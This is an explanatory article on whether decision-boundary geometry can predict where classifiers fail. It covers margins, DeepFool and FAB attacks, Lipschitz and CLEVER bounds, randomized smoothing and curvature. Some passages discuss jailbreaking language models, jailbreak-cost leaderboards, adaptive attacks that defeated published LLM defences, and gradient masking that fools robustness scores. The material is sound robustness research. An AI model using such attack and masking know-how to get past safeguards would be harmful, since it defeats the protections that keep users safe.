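# Can the geometry of decision boundaries predict where a model will misbehave?

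## Decision boundaries and what predicting failure would mean

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the assigned category changes. Around 2013, researchers found that a change too faint for a person to see can make an image classifier with excellent test scores switch categories, so the boundary must lie very close to ordinary images. This raised the hope that engineers could predict where a model will go wrong, before anyone relies on it or attacks it, by measuring how far the boundary is from an input, how it bends, and how finely the network divides the space nearby.

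### From scores to a boundary

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, so each picture is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category, and the category with the highest logit is its answer. The softmax formula raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. People usually read the largest of these as the model's confidence.

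Suppose a model's inputs are pairs (*x*, *y*), its logit for category A is 2*x* + *y*, and its logit for category B is *x* + 3. The two logits are equal where *x* + *y* = 3, and this straight line is the decision boundary. The model answers A on one side of the line and B on the other. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary of a real network in the same way, as the inputs at which the logits of two categories are equal. With more than two categories, the tied logits must be the two highest.

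At the point (1, 1) the logits are 3 and 4, so the model answers B. The logit margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits, is 1, and the softmax turns it into a confidence of 73%. If we multiply both logits by ten everywhere, the logit margin at (1, 1) rises to 10 and the confidence to more than 99.9%, but the boundary line does not move. So the logit margin, though easy to compute, does not measure how far a point is from the boundary.

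The distance itself depends on how one measures a change. A norm is a rule that gives a change a single size, and three are common in this field:

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. By this rule (1, 1) is about 0.71 from the line.
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all the coordinates. The distance is 1.
- The ℓ∞ norm (say "ell-infinity") counts only the largest change to any one coordinate. The distance is 0.5, because raising both coordinates by 0.5 reaches the line.

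The choice of norm matters far more for images. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 of the full range, a common limit in robustness tests, has an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of 1.7. Changing a single value from zero to its maximum has size 1 under both norms. This single change is therefore about thirty times as large as the shift under ℓ∞, but smaller than the shift under ℓ2. A claim that an input lies "far from the boundary" means little without a stated norm.

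A boundary in 3,072 dimensions can't be drawn in full, so Paiton and colleagues plot it on a flat slice through the space. Distances within the slice are accurate, whereas projecting the whole space onto a page distorts distances and can put distant points on the same spot. How the boundary looks depends heavily on the slice's direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), shows several slices through one image. The boundary looks sharply curved in some and flat in others, and in a slice along two random directions it is nowhere near the image.

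A flat boundary near an image can explain why random noise rarely fools a classifier that a chosen change fools easily. Only one direction leads straight to a flat boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step typically moves only about 1/√3072, or 1/55, of its length in that direction, so noise has to be about 55 times larger than the smallest chosen change that crosses the boundary. Testing a model with noise can therefore miss a boundary that is very close.

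The boundary is also close in many directions. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on through dozens of directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly. In a network with ordinary training, the changes needed to cross the boundary became visible only beyond about the fiftieth direction.

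### Three kinds of failure

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The modification is usually small, and failures caused by small changes fit the geometry best, because the change moves the input only a short distance to cross the decision boundary.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The relevant boundary separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. Text has no obvious equivalent of shifting every pixel slightly, and a successful jailbreak may look nothing like the request it replaces, so a short step has to be defined differently for language models.

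Errors can occur without an attacker under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or customers start writing about new products. These errors have the weakest link to the decision boundary, because a boundary measurement can show how easily an answer would change but not whether it is right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. The inputs contained no digits, but the classifier's scores placed them far from a tie between classes.

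### Which prediction?

Claims that geometry "predicts failure" can refer to quite different tasks, and success at one does not carry over to another.

One task is to find ordinary inputs for which a small change could flip the model's prediction. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) does this for unaltered test images. A variant is to predict how much computation an attack will need. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) computes a score from the slope and curvature of a model's output around a clean input, and uses it to estimate the relative computation that several attack algorithms will need. It studies attacks that stop a detector from detecting a person.

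Another task is to compare whole models, which for current language models is a matter of degree. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that every frontier system tested at the UK AI Security Institute could be jailbroken, but that the time this took ranged from minutes to hours. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) try to predict such differences among 79 models from a handful of answers each. Their geometry maps how similarly the models respond, so it gives only indirect evidence about any one model's decision boundary.

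The third prediction is whether an incoming input is itself an attack. This differs from finding fragile inputs, which are normal inputs that have an adversarial example close by, because an attack detector has to identify the adversarial example itself. It can only run once the input arrives, so it can raise an alarm during use but cannot inform a decision about whether to release the model. The other two predictions can be made before deployment.

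None of these is the same as detecting mistakes. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a fragile input may be on the right or wrong side of the boundary.

### Judging a predictor

Most measures in this field rank inputs from those that look most fragile to those that look safest. The simplest check compares that ranking with the true order. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, is the share of input pairs that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no association. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.78 means that the measure orders 89% of pairs correctly, and a τ of 0.28 means 64%.

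The question is often yes-or-no, such as whether changing each input value by at most 8/255 can flip the model's answer. The standard metric for such questions is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1.

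A user has to set the alarm somewhere, though, and the AUROC averages over all possible settings. A more practical figure fixes the alarm so that it catches 95% of the failures and then counts how many safe cases set it off as well. Ngnawé and colleagues report all these numbers for a range of networks that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples so as to resist them. They used the logit margin as the score. Three of their CIFAR-10 networks show how much can vary:

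| Network | Rank correlation (τ) | AUROC | False alarm rate with 95% of fragile inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA20 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 14% |
| XU80 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| DI0 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |

The logit margin identifies fragile inputs much better on XU80 than on DI0, as measured by AUROC. But it is equally useless on both for catching nearly every fragile input, because the last few have margins similar to those of safe inputs.

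Even on PA20, where the result is good, the share of false alarms depends on how common fragile inputs are. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 inputs are fragile, roughly the proportion in that experiment. The alarm catches 2,850 of them and also goes off for 14.4% of the 7,000 safe inputs, or 1,008, so about one alarm in four is false. Now suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 are fragile. The same alarm catches 95 of them and goes off for 1,426 of the 9,900 safe inputs, so about fifteen alarms in sixteen are false. The AUROC is 0.98 in both cases because it is based on pairs of one fragile and one safe input, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

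Hendrycks and Gimpel found this problem in real data. On handwritten digits, the classifier's confidence separated its errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.97. But only 1.7% of the answers were errors, and the area under the precision-recall curve was just 0.48. That area is roughly the share of flagged cases that are errors, averaged over looser and stricter thresholds for flagging. It is far better than the 0.017 that guessing would give, but much worse than an AUROC of 0.97 suggests. Failures that matter in deployed systems may well be rarer than 1.7%.

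### Two tests for any measure

A geometric measure with a respectable AUROC can still be pointless if something simpler does as well. For individual inputs, the obvious alternative is the model's own confidence, which needs no extra computation. Five years after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for detecting errors and unfamiliar data, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it "nontrivial to surpass". *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists published comparisons on unfamiliar data, in which the gains from methods that need more computation vary widely. In one broad comparison, confidence scored an AUROC of 0.726, and combining several networks raised it only to 0.728. In another, where the classifier was trained on images of clothing and the unfamiliar images were digits, a specialised method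 reached 0.955, compared with 0.843 for confidence.

The confidence baseline is also closely related to some geometric measures. With two categories, confidence is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m*)), where *m* is the logit margin. A two-category study that uses the logit margin as its geometric score therefore ranks every input exactly as the baseline does.

The alternative to comparing models by their geometry is to attack them and compare the results, which is now routine. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single attempt will extract help with chemical weapons from each of 54 models. In November 2026 the figures were 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead reports how much attacks cost. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300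 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A predictor saves little when a $300 attack gives the answer. It is more useful where attacks are expensive, or where a company has hundreds of configurations to check. Helm and colleagues found this pattern: their geometry added most when they used five test prompts or fewer per model, and simple counting caught up when they used more. In the tests that Davies describes, general capability was a weak predictor, with benchmark scores accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance.

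The other test is whether the measure still works against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence or detector. Results against a fixed set of old attacks have been a poor guide to this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. A sound evaluation lets the attacker target the quantity that the defence computes, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does for several jailbreak defences.

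Ngnawé and colleagues noticed that the logit margin, the gap between the top two logits, also flagged the adversarial examples they had generated. But their attack looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, so it stops just past the boundary, where the top two logits are still nearly tied. An attacker who knows that the margin is being checked could take a slightly longer step, which may carry the input to a point where the wrong answer's logit is well above the rest. Ngnawé and colleagues left such inputs to future work.

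Predictions made before deployment have a similar problem. The experiments count an input as safe if the attack needed a long step to change its classification. The length of that step is only an upper limit on the input's distance from the decision boundary, and a better attack may find a closer point on the boundary.

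## Margin: how far an input is from the boundary

The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point of the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, a single division gives it exactly. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large deep network, so researchers find upper and lower bounds. An attack gives an upper bound by finding a changed input that the model classifies differently. The lower bound comes from a mathematical proof that no smaller change can alter the classification up to a certain distance.

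### The exact distance for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two categories multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results and an offset. The sign of the total, called the score, determines the category. With weights (3, 4) and an offset of −5, the input (3, 2) has a score of 3 × 3 + 4 × 2 − 5 = 12. The score rises fastest in the direction of the weight vector (3, 4), by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. The boundary is where the score is zero, so the input is 12/5 = 2.4 away from it. The nearest boundary point is (1.56, 0.08).

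Multiplying the weights and the offset by ten raises the score to 120 and the length of the weight vector to 50, so the distance is still 2.4.

For the other norms, only the divisor changes. Under ℓ∞, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, so the distance is 12/7, or about 1.7. Under ℓ1, it is the largest absolute weight, so the distance is 12/4 = 3.

With several categories, we apply the same division to each rival of the winning category. We divide the gap between the two logits by the length of the difference between their weights. The smallest result is the margin, and it may come from a category other than the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 and can catch up at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, while the third category trails by 3 but can catch up at a rate of 3. The boundary with the runner-up is then 2 away, but the boundary with the third category is only 1 away.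 The logit margin doesn't reflect this because it uses only the top two logits.

### Searching for the boundary

In a deep network the rates of change differ from place to place, so no single set of weights will do. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, get round this by treating the network as linear for one step at a time:

1. Compute the logits at the current point, and the gradient of each, which is the list of rates at which the logit changes with each input value.
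2. Suppose that these rates hold everywhere. Every boundary is then flat, and the linear formula picks out the nearest.
3. Move to that boundary.
4. Check the network's actual answer. If it has not changed, start again from the new point.
5. Once it has changed, add up all the steps. The length of the total is the estimate of the margin.

For example, a classifier with one input *x* and score *x*² − 4 has a boundary at *x* = 2, so the true margin at *x* = 3 is 1. The score at *x* = 3 is 5 and the slope is 6, so DeepFool's first step has length 5/6 and lands at about 2.17. The second step, of 0.16, lands at 2.006. Further steps get shorter without crossing the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the total move by 2%, which carries the point to 1.98 and changes the classification. The estimated margin is 1.02. The first step alone would have underestimated the margin at 0.83.

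On GoogLeNet, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, the changes DeepFool found averaged 0.19% of the image's length as a vector. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes a single step, needed changes about 25 times as large. On a CIFAR-10 network, an optimisation method found changes nearly as small as DeepFool's, but it took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took about one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that crude attacks had sometimes given misleading results about which networks were robust.

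In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool, a fast way to estimate margins, to measure them after every pass through the training data. The average margin jumped after the first pass and then declined for the rest of ordinary training, even while the error rate on test images was still falling. Adversarial training largely prevented the decline. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, so the margin carries some information about errors, but the averages don't show how well it could separate individual misclassified images from correctly classified ones.

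DeepFool's weakness is that nothing pulls it back towards the original image. Each step moves towards the boundary that seems nearest to the current point, and the search stops at the first input that changes the model's answer. Croce and Hein (2019) address this in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Their attack, FAB, projects both the current point and the original input onto the estimated boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Whenever it finds an input that changes the answer, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and searches again. It can also restart from random points nearby, and it finishes by locating more precisely where the straight line back to the original crosses the boundary.

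Croce and Hein compared attacks by robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to a set amount. They tested six networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, each with five limits on the size of the change. Under the ℓ2 norm, robust accuracy averaged 56% against DeepFool and 36% against FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst of the 30 cases, the same network's robust accuracy was 91 percentage points higher against DeepFool than against the best attack.

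### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The length of the step an attack finds is an upper limit on the margin, because the attack may have missed a closer boundary point. Computing the exact margin is NP-hard for neural networks, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases, and exact methods do not scale to the networks people commonly use.

On larger photographs, Croce and Hein found FAB slightly weaker under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ than projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is a standard attack that takes repeated small steps to increase the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

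PGD can fail badly for a reason unrelated to the boundary. Croce and Hein attacked a published defence for CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per input value. The network's robust accuracy against ordinary PGD was 90.2%. After they divided all its logits by a million, which does not move the boundary, robust accuracy fell to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with larger PGD steps. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

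The very large logits had pushed the network's confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounded the gradient of the loss to zero, so PGD had no direction to follow. FAB uses the gap between two logits. The gap and its gradient grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as the general phenomenon in which a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist.

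### Lower bounds from the steepest slope

A security guarantee instead needs a lower bound on the margin, a distance within which no attack can succeed. The usual argument limits how fast the logits can change, using the Lipschitz constant, which is a function's steepest slope anywhere in a given region. If the highest logit exceeds another by 5 and this gap can shrink by at most 8 per unit of distance, the input has to move at least 5/8 = 0.625 before the two logits can be equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states the general result that the margin is at least the smallest value, across all other classes, of the logit gap divided by that gap's Lipschitz constant.

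For the one-input classifier above, the slope of *x*² − 4 is at most 8 within a distance of 1 from *x* = 3. The margin therefore lies between 0.625, the lower bound from the slope, and 1.02, the upper bound from DeepFool. The lower bound is loose because the steepest slope is at *x* = 4, on the side away from the boundary. A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so its lower bound equals the exact distance.

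Multiplying together a bound for each layer of a deep network is an easy way to get a safe value for the constant, but the product is often so large that the guaranteed distance is close to zero. A local constant, which covers only the area around one input, gives a much better bound. However, computing it requires finding the largest gradient in a region with thousands of dimensions, which is again intractable.

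*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves a version of this inequality and trains networks to increase the ratio. It enlarges the logit margin and reduces sensitivity by penalising changes in the output when noise is added. The inequality also limits how far past the boundary an attacker can push an input if they can change it only by a limited amount. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) bases a detector on this limit.

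### The CLEVER score and hidden gradients

Weng and colleagues estimated the local constant by sampling. For each image, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around it, computed the gradient of the logit gap at every point, and kept the largest gradient in each batch. Even the largest of 512,000 samples will usually fall short of the true maximum, so they used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, to estimate the shortfall. In this theory, the maxima of large samples can follow only three families of distribution. One has a finite upper end, and fitting it to the 500 batch maxima gives an estimate of the true maximum. The CLEVER score is the logit gap divided by this estimate, capped at the sampling radius.

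CLEVER needed no attack and ran on ImageNet networks far too large for exact methods. Its score estimates a lower bound on the margin, and a true lower bound can never exceed the size of the change made by a successful attack. For ResNet-50, with a randomly chosen wrong category as the target, the average score was 0.30, below the average change of 0.65 that the strongest attack needed. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack's change for between 15% and 25% of images, depending on the target category, though mostly by a small amount. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, this happened for at most 4% of images.

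Within months, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) described a simple way to inflate the score. A staircase function is placed in front of a fragile network and rounds each input value to one of 255 levels. Digital images already use about that many levels, so the network works as before and is just as fragile. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on one. The sampled gradients are therefore all zero, so the estimated slope is zero and the score is as high as it can go.

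Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so he replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, which satisfies the theory but is so narrow that samples miss it. A similar failure can happen by accident when a computer rounds tiny gradients to zero, and the user gets a high score with no warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is a tool for designers who can inspect their own network, and so can spot the staircase and compute gradients as if it were absent. The researchers tried this on an ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. With random target categories, the average score was 0.36 for the plain network, 0.26 with reduced colour depth and 0.28 with JPEG compression, so the preprocessing no longer raised the score.

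The reply helps only if the user knows that something in the network is masking gradients. False reassurance does the most harm when the user doesn't know this.

The same work added a version of the score that uses the slope at the input and a limit on how fast the slope can change. For the one-input classifier, this raises the lower bound from 0.625 to 0.74. On a CIFAR-10 network, the new score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up category, but for only 24% when the target was random. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* bases its forecast of attack effort on this version and does not present the score as a certified distance. A CLEVER-type score can be useful for ranking even when it is wrong as a bound, as long as masking does not differ between the things it ranks.

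### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids gradients altogether. It takes an existing classifier, feeds it many copies of the input with different random noise added to each, and returns the most common answer. The procedure as a whole is a new, smoothed classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that its answer cannot change within a certain ℓ2 distance, which depends only on the strength of the noise and on how the vote splits:

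*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input value, *p*_A is the winning category's share of the vote, and *p*_B is the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. In the worst case, the runner-up gets all the remaining votes and the formula simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*_A), the form given in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020). With σ = 0.25 and *p*_A = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

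The formula is easiest to understand for a flat boundary. The farther an input is from the boundary, the less of the noise falls on the other side, so the distance can be calculated from the vote share. A share of 0.9 puts the boundary 1.28 standard deviations away. The proof shows that, of all the classifiers that would produce the same vote, the one with a flat boundary is the easiest to attack. The distance calculated for a flat boundary is therefore safe for any other shape, and the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger one.

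The true vote share is unknown, so the user has to estimate it from samples. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard procedure, in which the user picks the winner from a small first sample, then uses a larger one to compute a cautious lower limit on its share. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, that limit is about 0.867 at 99.9% confidence. Using it instead of 0.9 reduces the guaranteed distance from 0.32 to 0.28. Certifying larger distances takes more samples. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), a distance of four times σ takes about 100,000 samples for a single input.

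A distance of 0.32 is also small by the standards of most robustness tests. On a CIFAR-10 picture, it covers a shift of about 1.5/255 in every value at once, whereas the usual ℓ∞ test allows 8/255. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, whose margin may be far smaller.

### Reading the margin from the logits

All these methods need many passes through the network for each input. FAB took 1 to 12 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in Croce and Hein's tests, depending on the number of restarts. The logit margin needs only the single pass that produces the model's answer. It is not a distance, but it can still rank inputs by their distance from the boundary if it puts them in the same order, and Ngnawé and colleagues studied when it does.

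They call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller margin also has the smaller logit margin. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack size, there is a cut-off on the logit margin that separates fragile inputs from safe ones without error.

To prove this, first suppose logit margins rank the inputs in the same order as their distances from the boundary. Take the fragile input farthest from the boundary and use its logit margin as the cut-off. Every other fragile input has a smaller or equal logit margin, and every safe input has a larger one. Now suppose the order is wrong for some pair, and choose an attack size between their distances from the boundary. The closer input is then fragile and the other safe, but the fragile one has a logit margin at least as large, so any cut-off that includes it also includes the safe one.

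A Lipschitz bound does not ensure that logit margins rank inputs in the same order as their distances from the boundary. Suppose the logit gap can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, and two inputs have margins of 0.1 and 0.2. Their logit margins can then be at most 1 and 2. Logit margins of 0.9 and 0.3 satisfy both limits but rank the inputs in the wrong order. Margin consistency requires the logit gap to close at roughly the same rate across inputs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) uses the same two quantities, the logit margin and the shift in the logits that a perturbation causes. A perturbation changes the answer only if it raises some rival's logit, relative to the winner's, by at least the logit margin.

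Real networks are never perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close they come. They collected 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. All had undergone some form of adversarial training. They ran FAB on all 10,000 test images for each network, with no limit on the size of the change, and used the size of the change it found as the margin. To check these margins, they compared the share of correctly classified images with a FAB distance above 8/255 to the robust accuracy from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, so FAB probably didn't miss many nearby boundary points, though both figures come from attacks.

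In 30 of the 32 networks, the rank correlation between logit margin and FAB distance was between 0.68 and 0.85. The logit margin reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 at identifying fragile images, meaning those whose predicted class could be flipped by a change of 8/255. At a threshold that caught 95% of the fragile images, it also flagged between 12% and 33% of the safe ones. The results were similar for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist ℓ2 attacks and for five ImageNet networks, where the correlations ran from 0.63 to 0.80.

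The last layer of these networks is a linear classifier that acts on features, the internal values that the earlier layers compute from the image. The exact formula for linear classifiers therefore applies in feature space, where the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the boundary if the weights of the different categories are equally far apart. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers of a margin-consistent network roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, at least in the direction of the boundary, so the logit margin would also track the image's own distance from the boundary. In line with this, the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest adversarial example was larger for images farther from the boundary, and it rose with the logit margin.

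The logit margin can also reduce the work needed to estimate a whole model's robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen test images and found the logit margin that best matched an attack size of 8/255. They then calculated the share of all 10,000 test images that were correctly classified with a logit margin above that value. For the consistent networks, this share was close to the robust accuracy measured by attacking the full test set.

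### Why two networks fail

The two exceptions are DI0 and XU80, the CIFAR-10 networks that did badly in the earlier comparison with PA20. Ngnawé and colleagues give no cause, but their results rule out some candidates. General weakness is not the problem, because XU80 has a robust accuracy of 64%, among the highest in the set, and the strength of the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy. Nor is it that the category weights in the last layer are unequally spaced. Replacing the logit margin with the exact distance in feature space corrects for that, and it hardly helped:

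| Network | Score | Rank correlation (τ) | AUROC | False alarm rate with 95% of fragile inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| DI0 | Exact distance in feature space | 0.32 | 0.71 | 81% |
| DI0 | Learned score | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| XU80 | Exact distance in feature space | 0.45 | 0.84 | 82% |
| XU80 | Learned score | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

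The training methods are a more promising explanation. DI0 was trained with MMA and XU80 with DyART, and both methods directly enlarge the margins of the training images. This might change distances in input space without a matching change in the logits. But *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) places a third method, TRADES, in the same margin-maximising family, and the two TRADES networks in the study had normal correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. A sister network of DI0, trained for ℓ2 attacks, had a correlation of 0.66, which was the lowest in its group but not a failure. Belonging to this family therefore doesn't explain the failures on its own, and the cause remains unknown.

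For the learned score in the table, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict an image's FAB distance from its features, using 5,000 training images, 1,000 of which they held back for validation. The improvement over the logit margin shows that the features of DI0 and XU80 contain information about the margin that the logits don't express. But both learned scores have a lower rank correlation than the plain logit margin has on any of the other networks, so the features may already lack some of the information. The fix also loses part of the method's appeal, because it requires attacking thousands of images first.

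A network like XU80 looks the same from outside as a consistent one, so anyone who wants to rely on the logit margin has to attack a sample of images first and check the correlation. A few hundred images are probably enough, because the estimate changed little with sample size. The check also fails if the attack fails, for example because of masked gradients.

### Networks without adversarial training

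None of the 32 networks had ordinary training. Leaving such networks out makes sense because, at an attack size of 8/255, nearly every input to an ordinary network is fragile. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, changes that averaged less than 5/255 made a small, undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassify its inputs. With so few safe inputs, a detector that flags everything is nearly correct. A smaller attack size would restore a mixture of fragile and safe inputs, but these results don't show whether the logit margin would separate them.

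A follow-up in medicine, *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), applies margin consistency to microscope images of lung tumours and repeats the restriction that margins can flag vulnerable samples in robust models but mean little in brittle ones. This considerably narrows the method's use, because adversarial training reduces accuracy and most deployed classifiers have not had it.

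When training continues well after a network has stopped making errors on its training data, the features of all images in a category tend to cluster around a single point. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that, even in robust networks, this could erase the differences between features that the logit margin relies on. In practice the clustering is incomplete, and they leave its effect on margin consistency to later work.

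### Margins in different directions

The margin is a single number, the distance from an input to the boundary in the direction where the boundary is closest. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured how this distance varies with direction. They restricted DeepFool to a chosen set of directions and recorded how far it had to move the input to reach the boundary.

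The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where two categories differed along one direction and the other 99 held only noise. A network trained on these data classified every test point correctly. The median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 when measured across all 99 others, and 102 when measured within three random directions that excluded the useful one. The network had placed its boundary across the one direction that separated the categories and was nearly insensitive to the rest.

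Real images do not come with labelled directions, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split the images by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up the fine detail. For handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while for CIFAR-10 they were more even across frequencies.

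This pattern might have come from the design of the networks, so the researchers swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. For digits and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, which now held the useful information. In another test, they deleted the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting network still classified about 90% of test images correctly, and its margins at high frequencies grew large. Networks thus seem to have small margins in the directions that helped them learn the task and large margins in directions where the training data held no useful information.

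The right distance for predicting failures depends on what will change the input. An attacker can choose the direction, so the relevant distance is the smallest margin. A blurred lens or a new scanner changes images in a particular way, and the distance in that direction may be many times larger. Such differences are visible only when margins are measured along suitable directions. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated their measurements along random directions, the contrast between short and long margins disappeared, because each random direction contains a little of the useful directions.

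## Curvature: how the boundary bends

The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point on the boundary. Curvature describes how the boundary bends around that point, and therefore how much farther away the boundary is in nearby directions. If the boundary bends towards the input, it is almost as close in many other directions.

### Measuring the bend

Suppose an input sits at (0, 0) in a plane and the nearest boundary point is (1, 0), so the margin is 1 for each of the three boundaries described here. If the boundary is the straight line *x* = 1, a straight path leaving the input at 45 degrees meets it after √2, or about 1.41. If the boundary bends towards the input along *x* = 1 − *y*²/4, the same path meets it after about 1.17. If it bends away along *x* = 1 + *y*²/4, the path touches it without crossing, after about 2.83.

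The boundary that bends towards the input has a curvature of 0.5 at (1, 0), and the one that bends away has a curvature of −0.5. The size of the curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point. Here, that radius is 2. Paiton and colleagues also treat curvature as positive when the boundary bends towards the input.

For a network, let *F* be a rival category's logit minus the logit of the current answer, so that *F* is negative at the input and zero on the boundary. The gradient ∇*F* points straight across the boundary, which makes its direction the boundary's normal vector. The Hessian *H* is the table of second derivatives of *F*, and it describes how the gradient changes from place to place. In a direction *v* that has length 1 and runs along the boundary, the curvature is

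κ(*v*) = *v*ᵀ*Hv* / ‖∇*F*‖

The numerator is the second derivative of *F* in the direction *v*, and the denominator is the length of the gradient. The boundary with curvature 0.5 has *F* = *x* + *y*²/4 − 1. At (1, 0), the second derivative of *F* in the *y* direction is 0.5 and the gradient has length 1, so the curvature is 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the curvature stays the same, unlike the logit margin.

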